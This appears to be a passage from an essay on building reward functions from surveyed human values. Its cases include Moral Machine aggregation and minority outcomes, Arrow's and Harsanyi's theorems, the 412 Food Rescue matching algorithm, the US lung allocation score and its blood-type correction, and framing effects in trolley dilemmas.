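Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what averaging does to minorities when there are several features. They imagined a majority and a minority, each with identical members, and gave everyone's list of weights the same overall size so that nobody could count for more by answering more predictably. Each list then works like an arrow, and the angle between two arrows measures how far the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they care about unrelated things, and at 180 degrees they want exactly opposite things. If all kinds of dilemma are equally likely, the minority wins the following shares of the disputes:

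| Angle between the groups | Minority of 40% | Minority of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 37% | 16% |
| 120° | 34% | 12% |
| 150° | 26% | 6% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% |

The minority always gets its way in a smaller share of cases than its share of the population, and this gap is widest when the disagreement is deepest. Whether this is unfair is a moral question. Many people would accept that 60 voters should prevail over 40 in a single decision, but a rule that decides thousands of crashes and never follows the minority's preference is harder to defend.

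These shares assume that everybody is honest. Suppose 60% of people care only about the number of lives and 40% only about whether pedestrians cross legally. Averaging their honest answers gives the two features weights of 0.6 and 0.4. But the majority could pretend to favour jaywalkers by reporting weights of 0.75 and −0.67. The new average is about 0.45 and 0, so legality no longer counts. Feffer and colleagues prove that a majority can always cancel out the minority in this way. In any stable state, where neither group can gain by changing the weights it reports, the majority wins every dispute. No stable state exists if the groups are close in size and want nearly opposite things.

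Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to lie, since they were playing an online game, and they chose between outcomes instead of stating weights. Manipulation would be more likely if a government announced that it would use the results of the next survey to program every car on the road.

Feffer and colleagues also consider other ways to combine the weights. Taking the median of each weight gives an individual no reason to lie, but with two groups the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Using the weights of one randomly chosen person gives nobody a reason to lie, and a 40% minority has a 40% chance of getting its way. But a single draw could make every car follow the weights of someone with very strange views, and a new draw for each crash would make the car's behaviour unpredictable. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula will be enough, and want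 people to debate their differences as well as vote.

### What Arrow and Harsanyi proved

Two theorems from the 1950s show why no formula can settle how to combine people's conflicting answers. One, by Kenneth Arrow, concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Arrow required a rule to work for any rankings people might have, to put one option above another if everyone does, and to rank two options only by how people rank those two. He also ruled out a dictator, a person whose preference always prevails. He proved that no rule meeting all these conditions can always produce a consistent ranking.

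The best-known example has three voters and a car that can brake in its lane, swerve left or swerve right. The first voter ranks the options left, right, brake. The second ranks them right, brake, left, and the third brake, left, right. Two of the three prefer left to right, two prefer right to braking, and two prefer braking to left. Each voter is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular, like those about Ana, Ben and Cara, so no utility function can represent them. If a survey collects only rankings, designers have to give up at least one of Arrow's conditions to be sure of getting a social utility function.

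Noothigattu and colleagues avoid the circle because they add up scores, which contain more information than rankings. John Harsanyi's theorem gives some support for adding scores. It assumes that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is. Society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones.

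The theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of their choices but gives them ten times as much influence on the sum. So even a perfect record of everyone's choices could not show how much each person should count. Noothigattu and colleagues in effect weight people by how predictable their answers are, Feffer and colleagues scale each person's list of weights to the same size, and Hibbard puts every rating between 0 and 1. The same answers could lead to different decisions under each of these scales, and designers have to justify their choice of scale on moral grounds.

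### When people can ask for equal treatment

Averaging can only combine the answers that a survey allows. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose who should die, so they could not say that the car should ignore a person's gender or age. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain general questions about how to program self-driving cars. Some had to choose between two groups, while others could also choose to treat both equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option.

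In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues noted that the first two options mentioned killing, as in "kill children and save elderly people", but the third said only that the car should treat their lives equally. They suggested that fewer people would choose equality if the option said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly tested this with a third option in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. It remained very high for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

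Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set for each of the nine factors after the 13 dilemmas, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The most common setting among 585,531 visitors was equal treatment for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age. Most of the visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas, but their slider settings showed that they did not want cars to act on that preference. Awad and colleagues accept that people would probably be unhappy if cars did so.

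However, each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference from the 13 dilemmas rather than at the midpoint, and this may have drawn the final settings towards the earlier answers. The results for gender and status are therefore more convincing, since visitors settled on equality despite the starting point, but the result for age is less convincing.

A designer can build equal treatment into a score by giving gender a weight of zero. But averaging forced choices will not produce that zero if most people save women when they have to choose. Researchers therefore have to ask separately whether a feature should count at all, as those in the kidney study did before measuring how much it should count.

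### Children and the German rule

The survey and official policy differ most clearly on age. In 2017, a German ethics commission proposed rules for automated driving, which Awad and colleagues describe as the only official guidelines on these choices at the time. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, which matches the survey. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, but sparing the young was among the strongest preferences in the survey. Rule 9 also takes no clear position on whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

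Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. They do not conclude that Germany should change the rule. Their warning is politically reasonable, but a backlash would not show that the rule is wrong.

It is also unclear whether the public rejects the rule. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants said that cars should treat children and elderly people equally, as the rule requires. People may support equality as a general policy and still want to save the child when they see the two groups in a picture. If so, a designer has to decide which judgement should govern the car, and collecting more answers of either kind won't help.

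The voting-based system could accommodate the rule, because Noothigattu and colleagues intended the vote only for cases that technical measures and the law leave open. Their model counts girls, women and elderly women separately. A designer could comply by merging these categories before fitting the weights and keeping the number of people as a feature.

### Popular prejudices

Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that forces people to choose between Black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might reveal a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want racist cars on the road. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) gives the real example of anti-Roma prejudice, which is widespread in Europe and held by the majority in some areas. A model trained on typical answers there could learn to discriminate. The paper contrasts moral judgement with a famous contest in which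 people's average guess of an ox's weight came very close to the true weight, which anyone could check.

Noothigattu and colleagues quote a reply by Conitzer and others, who argue that combining many people's views may cancel out individuals' moral mistakes. As with Hibbard's averages, this doesn't correct a prejudice that most people share, and averaging would override the minority who don't. The Moral Machine data contain a hint of this problem. In countries with more economic inequality, people gave more priority to high-status characters, which suggests that their answers partly reflect the conditions they live in.

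A better reply is to let the law exclude some features before anyone votes, as the German rule does. The Moral Machine had already excluded race, though its characters differed in gender, fitness and status. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that leaving out race is itself an ethical choice, and argues that the resulting system is neither an accurate picture of the culture nor grounded in ethics. Excluding race is surely right, but the survey results cannot justify it.

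### Rare crashes and ordinary risks

Critics also object that a car will almost never have to choose between two groups of victims. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how often such choices arise, because drivers who die cannot describe what they faced and survivors may not have noticed that they had a choice. They add that society needs a rule in advance, however rare the cases are.

The reply justifies having some rule, but most of a car's ethical decisions will concern small risks. When a car overtakes a cyclist, for example, moving further out protects the cyclist but brings the passengers closer to oncoming traffic. Awad and colleagues recognise that cars will have to divide risk in such cases, but to keep the project manageable, they made every outcome in their dilemmas certain.

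The averaged weights cannot simply fill this gap. They come from how often people chose one outcome over another and, like Freedman and colleagues on the kidney scores, Noothigattu and colleagues warn against treating such frequencies as measures of how much value an outcome has. The survey also left out delay, so a designer could learn from it which group people would spare, but not how much a car should slow down to make a collision less likely.

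Some researchers also use moral dilemmas as benchmarks to test whether a machine's decisions are ethical. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) discusses this use of the Moral Machine and notes that, according to Awad, the experiment was originally meant only to describe people's preferences. A car that matches the majority's answers would do well on such a benchmark even where the majority is prejudiced.

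### Two raters and a utilitarian target

Human judgements can also conflict with an ethical theory that designers have chosen. *The Ethical Decision Head*, the August 2026 study that proposed a partly learned reward for autonomous vehicles, tested an agent on 200 simulated scenarios with an unavoidable collision. The agent could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Its utilitarian target was the action that would harm the fewest pedestrians, which the researchers determined using a written codebook.

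The human feedback came from two college raters who had never formally studied utilitarian or Kantian ethics. They compared pairs of the car's possible paths and chose the more ethical one, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to their choices. After two million training steps, the agent chose the utilitarian action in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the agent directly on a reward from the simulated environment, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

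The researchers conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked active intervention, and that the agent learned these preferences accurately. They report that the agent departed from the utilitarian rule in favour of self-sacrifice in about half of the scenarios. Both preferences are plausible, and people often judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act.

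However, the agent never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, although that was the correct utilitarian action in 100 of them. It sometimes swerved right. A dislike of intervention might explain why the agent stayed on course, but it's hard to see why two people would object to swerving left and not right. A technical failure is at least as likely. According to one caption in the paper, the cause was the reward model fitting noise in the raters' choices, which conflicts with the claim that the agent learned their values faithfully. It would help to know how often the raters themselves preferred self-sacrifice, but the results describe only the agent's actions.

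The comparison also has limits, which the researchers acknowledge. Two raters cannot represent the public, and 200 scenarios are few. The researchers kept no statistics on how well the codebook's developers agreed with one another. The 42.5% figure is a test result, while the 90.3% figure is a peak during training, so the true difference may be smaller.

Even if the raters did prefer self-sacrifice, the meaning of the low score would depend on what designers want the car to do. If they want a utilitarian car, the score counts as a failure. Designers who want the car to follow human judgement would need to compare the agent's actions with the raters' own choices, because the 42.5% measures only how often the agent agreed with the codebook.

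## Donated food and donor lungs: weights set by stakeholders

A food charity in Pittsburgh and the network that distributes donor organs in the United States each consulted people involved in their allocation decisions about how to weigh competing priorities. These were real decisions, whereas nobody had to act on the choices between strangers that visitors made on the Moral Machine website. The organ network's rule has been in force since March 2023, and one of its numbers has since turned out to be wrong.

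### A vote on every donation

The charity, 412 Food Rescue, collects food that shops and caterers would otherwise throw away. A dispatcher picks an organisation to receive each donation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day one dispatcher handled over 100 donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, often because dispatchers chose whatever was convenient. The charity wanted to send more food where the need was greater. But donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers.

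Over a year, the researchers built a matching algorithm with three of the charity's staff, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. They chose eight factors based on earlier interviews: travel time; the number of clients; poverty, income and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood; the type of food; the time since the last donation; and the number of recent donations. They left out addresses and types of organisation because these might have hinted at clients' race, gender or age and invited prejudice.

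Each participant first made 40 to 50 choices between pairs of invented recipients. A program then used the same kind of model as the Moral Machine voting system to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand. Later they saw how well the learned model and their own rule predicted their answers to 50 new questions, and chose one to represent them without knowing which was which. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models were right 83% of the time on average and the handwritten rules 78%.

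The two methods sometimes brought out different priorities in the same person. One staff member favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote her rule, but the paired questions reminded her of her daily work, and she focused more on travel time. She kept the learned model. A shelter director kept his handwritten rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%, because he thought a policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case choices. He could not use predictive accuracy to choose between the rule and the model, because it was measured against those same choices.

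For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the available recipients, and the system combines the rankings with a Borda count. If there are 100 recipients, each ranking gives 99 points to the first and none to the last. Every ranking therefore covers the same range of points, and nobody gains influence by having larger weights, as they could when Noothigattu and colleagues averaged weights directly.

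The groups had unequal influence, however. All but one participant thought a group's share of the vote should depend on its role, and their proposals averaged 46% for the charity's staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. Each group's share was split equally among its members, so each of the three employees had about 15% of the vote and each of the eight recipient organisations had 3%. If only four recipient organisations had taken part, each would have had 6%.

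Lee and colleagues explain that the people who eat the food had no vote because they generally don't know how it reaches them, and because the charity, for privacy reasons, had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. These staff know their clients, but they also have an interest in how much food their own organisation gets. The researchers think it is almost impossible for participants to gain by misreporting their priorities, because each participant's model votes on many unpredictable donations. But a large food pantry's size stays the same from one donation to the next, so the pantry could gain from a model that favours large organisations.

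### Shorter drives and a more even spread

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on the charity's records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
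| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on both of the charity's aims, but this compares a simulation with the dispatchers' actual results. The simulation excluded recipients that were closed or didn't handle the type of food donated. Real recipients may also have had no room in the fridge, which could explain some of the dispatchers' longer trips.

The factors themselves also explain part of the more even spread. Two of the eight are how recently and how often a recipient has had food, so any rule that gives them much weight will spread donations more evenly. Random selection spread the food more evenly still. The researchers did not test a rule written by the charity or a programmer alone, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the stakeholders' weights.

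Every participant said that including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. Seeing one another's models had mixed effects. One employee had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives. When she found that many did not, she began to question her own emphasis on travel time. A volunteer who cared most about poverty, income and access to food learned that the staff gave these less weight. She still called the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less.

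The finished tool shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked recipients, with reasons, and the dispatcher chooses. The researchers built it into the charity's software and tested it with participants, but in 2019 daily use was still the next step. A dispatcher who can pick any of the twelve may well keep picking familiar names, and a test on old records cannot show whether this happens.

### One score for lungs

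The rule for donor lungs is a published formula that ranks patients whenever a lung becomes available. It is not an AI system, but it is a utility function whose weights come partly from a public exercise. It also has official force, unlike any of the reward functions for drones or cars.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rule for allocating donor lungs. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explained to the network's board a proposal to replace the old system, which sorted patients into 36 categories by features such as age, blood type and distance from the donor, and only then ranked the patients within each category. Because one boundary was 250 nautical miles from the donor, a patient 251 nautical miles away could be ranked below a much less urgent patient 249 nautical miles away.

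The new system gives each patient a rating from 0 to 100 on nine attributes, multiplies each rating by a weight, and adds the results:

Score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₉r₉

The weights sum to 100%, so the highest possible score is 100. No single factor is an absolute barrier any more, and a patient's greater urgency can make up for distance.

### Comparing priorities in pairs

To help choose the weights, the network invited patients, professionals and the public to complete an online exercise in 2020. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people did so. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% of them and patients 31%, a group that was mostly transplant recipients and their families. Respondents spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise.

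Respondents compared six criteria two at a time, such as priority for the sickest candidates and priority for those likely to survive at least a year after a transplant. For each pair, they said which should matter more, and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). This method, the analytic hierarchy process, treats the answers as ratios. Suppose someone rates children as twice as important as urgency, and urgency as three times as important as distance. If they also rate children as six times as important as distance, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 fit all three answers. If they instead say nine times, no weights fit exactly, and the method finds a compromise. People state the strength of each preference directly, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require.

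The groups disagreed about which criterion should come first. Only transplant hospital staff chose urgency. Staff at organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors, gave top priority to patients who had once donated an organ, a criterion every other group ranked last or second to last. Alcorn reports averages that count six groups equally, so this minority view had a sixth of the total influence regardless of how many people held it.

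| | Old policy | Exercise | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% |
| Hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 5% | 18% | 15% |
| Under 18 | 4% | 22% | 20% |
| Earlier living donor | none | 11% | 5% |
| Efficiency (distance and travel) | 81% | 10% | 10% |

The old policy had no explicit weights, so a research firm estimated them from past matches. The estimated weight on distance was 81%. Alcorn explains that it was so high because it came from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. The weight was far lower over more realistic distances because, like the weights on the traveller's time and fuel, it depends on the scale.

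The same difficulty affects the public's answers. Respondents were asked about surviving for one year, but the committee in charge later switched to expected survival over five. It did so because about 90% of patients survive the first year, so a one-year measure hardly distinguishes between them, and because some respondents had asked for a longer view. But the switch also changed what the weight means. An extra year of expected survival would earn 25 points if the 25 points were spread over one year, but it earns only 5 when they are spread over five. One respondent had written, "My vote would be different for longer-term outcomes."

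### What the committee changed

The network's lung committee, which worked mostly with clinical evidence, took the exercise itself instead of simply adopting the averages. Its members gave urgency a weight of 27%, one and a half times the community's figure. OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020) records that they discussed their differences before retaking the exercise.

The committee then had ten sets of weights simulated. The second round of simulations predicted 435 deaths on the waiting list under the old rules and 260 under the weights the committee eventually chose. Giving urgency twice the weight of survival lowered the prediction to 231, but the committee preferred equal weights because they produced the best combined survival before and after transplant. Miller and Alcorn also cite the public's support for equal weights, and say that respondents wanted urgency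 and survival each to count for about a quarter of the score. Alcorn's group averages were only 18% and 19%. The two documents may be averaging the responses differently, but only the higher figure matches the adopted policy.

Modelling also set limits on some weights. Raising the weight for child patients above 20% did little to improve their access to transplants. A weight above 10% for blood type risked leaving patients with types A and AB worse off than those with types O and B.

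The committee cut the weight for past living donors to 5%, although respondents had favoured more than twice that. It argued that these patients very rarely need lungs, and that a higher weight would leave less for the other attributes. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because reducing all the other weights in proportion would have kept patients who had never donated in the same order relative to one another.

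The committee also chose the curve that turns each medical fact into a rating. Points for survival rise in a straight line, because the committee counted each expected day after a transplant equally. The urgency curve is steep for patients with little time left. The committee reasoned that someone who can wait four days loses a quarter of their remaining opportunity in a day, while someone who can wait 100 days loses 1%. The 2020 exercise covered neither curve, though people could comment on the full proposal in 2021.

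### Two patients for one lung

Two invented patients are waiting for lungs at the same hospital. One is a girl of nine with blood type A, in the more urgent of the two classes for children under 12. The other is a man of 50 with type O whose urgency rating is 75.608 and who can expect to live for 3.6 of the five years after a transplant. Neither has been a living donor, and we assume that both get 9 of the 10 points for efficiency and none for height or antibodies. The blood type points come from *Implementation notice* (2023), issued by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which runs the system.

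| | Maximum | Girl | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25 | 1.91 | 18.90 |
| Survival | 25 | 18.63 | 18.00 |
| Blood type | 5 | 0.30 | 5.00 |
| Under 18 | 20 | 20.00 | 0 |
| Efficiency | 10 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| **Total, with zeros elsewhere** | **100** | **49.84** | **50.90** |

The man gets the first offer. If we keep the same ratings but use the average weights from the public exercise, splitting the 18% for hard-to-match patients equally among its three parts, the girl comes first by about 46.9 to 42.3. The committee's adjustments, which look modest in the table of weights, therefore change who is offered the lung in this case.

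The girl's urgency score is low because the formula for older patients doesn't work for children under 12. The committee instead gave these children the average for their class, and even the more urgent class gets less than 2 of the 25 points. When some people objected during the public consultation, the committee replied that simulated deaths among these children fell from 11 to 8, and that a hospital could apply for an exception.

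The formula also contains exchange rates like those the farm robot's designers needed. Each extra year of expected survival, within the five-year limit, is worth 5 points. Being a child is worth 20 points, the same as four extra years, and having once donated an organ is worth 5, the same as one. A patient who joins the list the day before turning 18 keeps all 20 points but would get none of them by joining a day later. The committee planned to watch for changes in when hospitals register patients.

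### The missing blood types

The new score took effect on 9 March 2023. Three months later, a monitoring report showed that patients with blood type O were receiving a smaller share of lung transplants than before, which the simulations had not predicted. The simulations had failed to exclude incompatible blood types, although the real allocation system did, according to *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type*, a notice from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network.

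The omission mattered because type O patients can take lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to anyone. In the simulation, type O patients could receive lungs they couldn't use in reality, so they seemed to need less help than they did. The original curve gave them less than half of the 5 points for blood type. Under that curve, the man in the example would have scored below 48.4 and the girl would have received the first offer.

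The network consulted the public for two weeks and corrected the points on 27 September, less than seven months after the launch. It estimated that type O patients had received about 35 fewer transplants in the first three months because of the error. A University of Colorado team's estimate was higher, at 138 fewer transplants for these patients (Medical Xpress, 2024). According to HRSA's notice, transplants for type O patients rose after the correction.

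Lung transplant rates were still rising six months after the launch, according to a December 2023 notice reposted in AlloCare's *Black kidney candidates are receiving waiting time modifications*. The simulations had projected a slightly lower rate, because patients who could safely wait would wait longer. The score may not have caused the rise, since the number of donors may also have changed.

Lungs were the first organ to move to this system. In the summer of 2023, the network was also collecting comments on efficiency and organ use in a version for kidneys and pancreases. The American Society of Transplantation (2023) was among the respondents.

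The blood type correction left the official weight at 5%. But type O patients now get all 5 points and type AB patients still get none, so the gap between them more than doubled. The network did not repeat the exercise on priorities and had little reason to, since it still aimed to give patients of every blood type a proportional chance and only the calculation had failed. If monitoring had instead shown that children were doing well at the expense of sicker adults, the network could not have decided from the data alone whether to change the weights. Valapour and colleagues point out that the score is modular, so the network can adjust one component to reflect the changing values of the transplant community. The network would need to ask the community again before making that kind of adjustment.

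The food charity's rule is easier to change in this respect. Participants can replace their models by answering new questions, as 13 did during the study, and the charity can add participants or change the groups' shares of the vote. But in 2019 the charity lacked the network's other advantage, a record of what happened once people were using the rule.

### Participation as approval

Critics of public consultation argue that it can lend approval to decisions officials have already made. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines a tool that Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used since 2016 to score the risk to children when someone calls its child welfare hotline. The county's documents describe community engagement as a priority and mention six meetings about the project, but the official record never mentions a concern that researchers documented with affected families,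 even as one considered and rejected. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI as evidence that participation can bring an algorithm closer to local values, but warns that people may tire of repeated consultations that change nothing.

Part of this criticism applies to the lung score. The network's board had adopted the general framework in 2018, and the committee chose the criteria before the public weighed them. Federal rules already limited how much a patient's location could count, so respondents who gave distance a low weight were supporting a change that officials wanted anyway. Alcorn reminded the committee that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey". It would be misleading to tell a patient who did not receive a lung that the public had chosen the weights.

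The exercise still had some influence. The committee considered weights of 10%, 15% and 20% for efficiency and chose the one respondents had favoured. It also published the respondents' preferred weight for earlier living donors next to its own lower one, with its reasons, so anyone who disagrees can see what to challenge. Allegheny County's documents contain no such record for the families' concern.

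In the food project, participants had more direct power, because their models vote on every donation. They had less say over the voting system itself. Three found it hard to think of an alternative to the Borda count, and one donor considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. His trust may have been deserved, but it isn't evidence that the rule is fair to the charity's clients. Lee and colleagues had interviewed clients for an earlier study but left them out of building the algorithm, and planned to include them in the next version.

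## A runaway mine train: how framing changes the answer

As the lung exercise suggested, answers can depend on what a question mentions, which gives critics another objection to basing reward functions on surveys. If people's values vary with the context, a survey may show only what they value while filling it in. The objection is most worrying when the change in context seems trivial.

In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) told some participants that engineers had programmed a robot, which is presumably true of any robot. The share who thought the robot should sacrifice one person to save four fell by about ten percentage points.

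### Four versions of one dilemma

In the story, four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If it stays on its track, it will crash into a wall and kill all four. An agent at the scene can switch it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Each of 1,002 adults in the United States read one of four versions, about 250 people per version. They then answered yes or no to whether it was permissible to divert the train and whether the agent should do it.

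| Whom participants judged | Should divert | Permissible to divert |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 73.1% | 71.1% |
| A robot | 78.7% | 71.1% |
| A robot programmed by the company's engineers | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 65.3% | 62.9% |

In the last version, the robot still operates the switch, but participants judge whether the engineers should program it to divert the train. With these versions, Chen and Xie can distinguish three standards a designer could follow: how a person should act, how a machine should act, and how a designer should program a machine.

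The evidence for some differences is much stronger than for others. On whether the agent should divert the train, the plain robot scored 10.4 points above the programmed robot (p = 0.008) and 13.4 points above the engineers (p = 0.001). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the versions made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The engineers scored 7.8 points below the repairman, a difference that narrowly misses that threshold (p = 0.058), and the programmed robot's 4.8-point gap from the repairman could easily be chance (p = 0.233).

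Both versions that mention engineers scored 8 to 9 points lower on permissibility than both versions that don't. These differences are borderline, with p-values from 0.027 to 0.053. Chen and Xie made ten such comparisons, and a strict correction for that number would lower the significance threshold to 0.005, which only the 13.4-point gap would meet.

There is therefore good evidence that people hold designers to a stricter standard than a robot that seems to act by itself, but weaker evidence that they hold designers to a stricter standard than a human at the scene. Chen and Xie also found no discernible difference between the repairman and the plain robot, but their groups were too small to rule one out. The true gap on the "should" question could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points in the repairman's favour to 13 in the robot's.

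Random changes in individual answers, like those Boerstler and colleagues measured, don't explain the secure results, because they would affect all four groups alike.

### From percentages to a penalty

A majority in every group favoured diverting the train, so a designer who only needs a verdict on this case gets the same one each time. The differences matter more when somebody turns the shares into numbers. Suppose another survey has valued each life at 0.6 points, and the reward function subtracts a penalty k for killing someone by intervening. Diverting the train saves three more lives than it costs, so its advantage over doing nothing is

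3(0.6) − k

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the robot's 78.7% into an advantage of 1.31 and the engineers' 65.3% into 0.63. This makes the penalty k 0.49 under the machine standard and 1.17 under the designer standard. If the train carried only two miners, diverting it would save one more life than it took, a gain worth 0.6. The robot would divert the train under the smaller penalty but let the two miners die under the larger one. Treating shares as strengths of preference is risky, as it was with the kidney scores, but a reward model fitted to these answers would do so.

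The answer also depends on which question is asked. Participants judged the repairman and the robot identically when asked only about permissibility. About 9% of participants (89 people) said that the agent should divert the train even though doing so was impermissible. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic dilemma, the duty to save lives may override the prohibition on killing without cancelling it. A reward function could subtract points for breaking the prohibition, but once the total favours diverting the train, the agent cannot treat the act as both required and wrong.

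### Why earlier experiments disagree

Researchers had compared judgements of humans and machines before. The philosopher Markus Kneer uses the term "value fork" for cases in which we want artificial agents to realise different moral values from human agents in otherwise identical situations (abstract for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Seminar: Value Forks*, 2025). The 2015 study by Malle and colleagues, which supplied the mine train scenario, found a value fork. Its participants expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person for four, according to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022). The paper also cites a set of more than 80 experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions.

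Chen and Xie didn't find this difference between humans and robots, and later work by Malle's group gives it less support than the 2015 study did. Chen and Xie report that in thirteen studies Malle and colleagues published in 2025, people held humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas but blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz had found a related pattern in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, where robots got more blame for inaction than for action and humans got more blame for action. Someone can think that both agents should divert the train and still sympathise with a repairman who couldn't bring himself to do it. A designer who collects blame ratings may therefore find a difference that a question about what to do would miss.

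The answer also depends on the dilemma. Kneer and Viehoff argued in 2025 that people are unlikely to want different decisions from humans and AI systems where most already want a human to save the larger number. They did find a difference in the allocation of scarce resources, where people more often wanted fairness put ahead of total welfare when an AI system was deciding than when a human was. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, that used a rescue dilemma in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot's decision to rescue one innocent victim more favourably than a decision to rescue two people who were to blame for the accident. Both findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply want machines to maximise good outcomes.

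### Choosing between the three standards

Earlier surveys usually adopted one of the three standards without discussing it. The kidney studies asked participants which patient should get the organ, a question close to the human standard. The Moral Machine asked what a self-driving car should do, while Bigman and Gray's survey asked how to program one. The strong support for equal treatment among Bigman and Gray's participants may be partly due to this difference as well as to the extra answer option.

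The human standard is familiar, but it partly reflects human limits. A repairman has seconds to decide and may panic, so people may ask less of him than of someone who could plan ahead. The machine standard allows for a robot's different abilities, but it is unclear what that standard is if one extra clause about engineers moves it by ten points. The designer standard best fits a person writing a reward function, who has time to think and whose numbers will apply to every future case. But if a stricter rule for designers keeps the robot from diverting the train, four miners die instead of one, and those four might reasonably object to dying so that an engineer can have a clear conscience.

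Chen and Xie leave the choice open and call it normative. They offer two explanations for the stricter judgements. People may accept a sacrifice in an emergency but object to an engineer making it a standing policy, or they may object to giving such decisions to a machine at all. The second explanation fits *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, in which Bigman and Gray found this aversion in nine studies spanning driving, law, medicine and the military.

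Participants' written reasons partly help explain these responses, though Chen and Xie sorted them with a language model and treat the results as tentative. The share whose main reason was that robots shouldn't make such decisions rose from 7.6% for the plain robot to 12.4% for the programmed one. It was 5.6% for the engineers, who had the lowest support, so an aversion to machines deciding probably doesn't explain that result. More people gave reasons based on duties or prohibitions for the engineers (26.7%) than for the plain robot (17.3%). This is compatible with an objection to standing policies, but people don't always object to policies that count lives. Kneer and Hannikainen found elevated support for utilitarian triage policies in three studies during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to an abstract on PhilArchive, though rationing care may seem different from steering a train at someone.

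The explanation affects what a designer should do. If people object to the policy, the robot needs a larger penalty for killing by intervention. If they object to the machine deciding, no size of penalty is right, and a person should keep control of the switch. Participants had no way to express this second objection in their answers to the experiment's two questions.

### When a prediction changes the weights

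Some changes in context give people information that ought to affect their answers. In *How Does Predictive Information Affect Human Ethical Preferences?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised experiment on kidney allocation. They compared verifiable information, such as a patient's age or blood test results, with predictive information, such as a forecast of the probability that the transplant will succeed. Having a forecast significantly changed how participants weighed the verifiable facts. It also mattered whether the forecast came from an AI system or from human doctors.

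One plausible reason is that people use facts like age to make their own forecasts. Suppose respondents who see only ages take 0.04 points off a patient's score for each year of age, mostly because they expect older patients to do worse. Once they also see each patient's chance of success, they might take off only 0.01. A designer who adds a term for predicted success but keeps the 0.04 will count the same concern twice. A 70-year-old would then score 1.6 points lower than a 30-year-old because of age alone, instead of 0.4 points lower.

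The chance of success is a morally relevant difference between patients, so this kind of context-dependence isn't a defect in people's values. The solution is to include the chance of success in the reward function as a feature and measure the other weights with it present.

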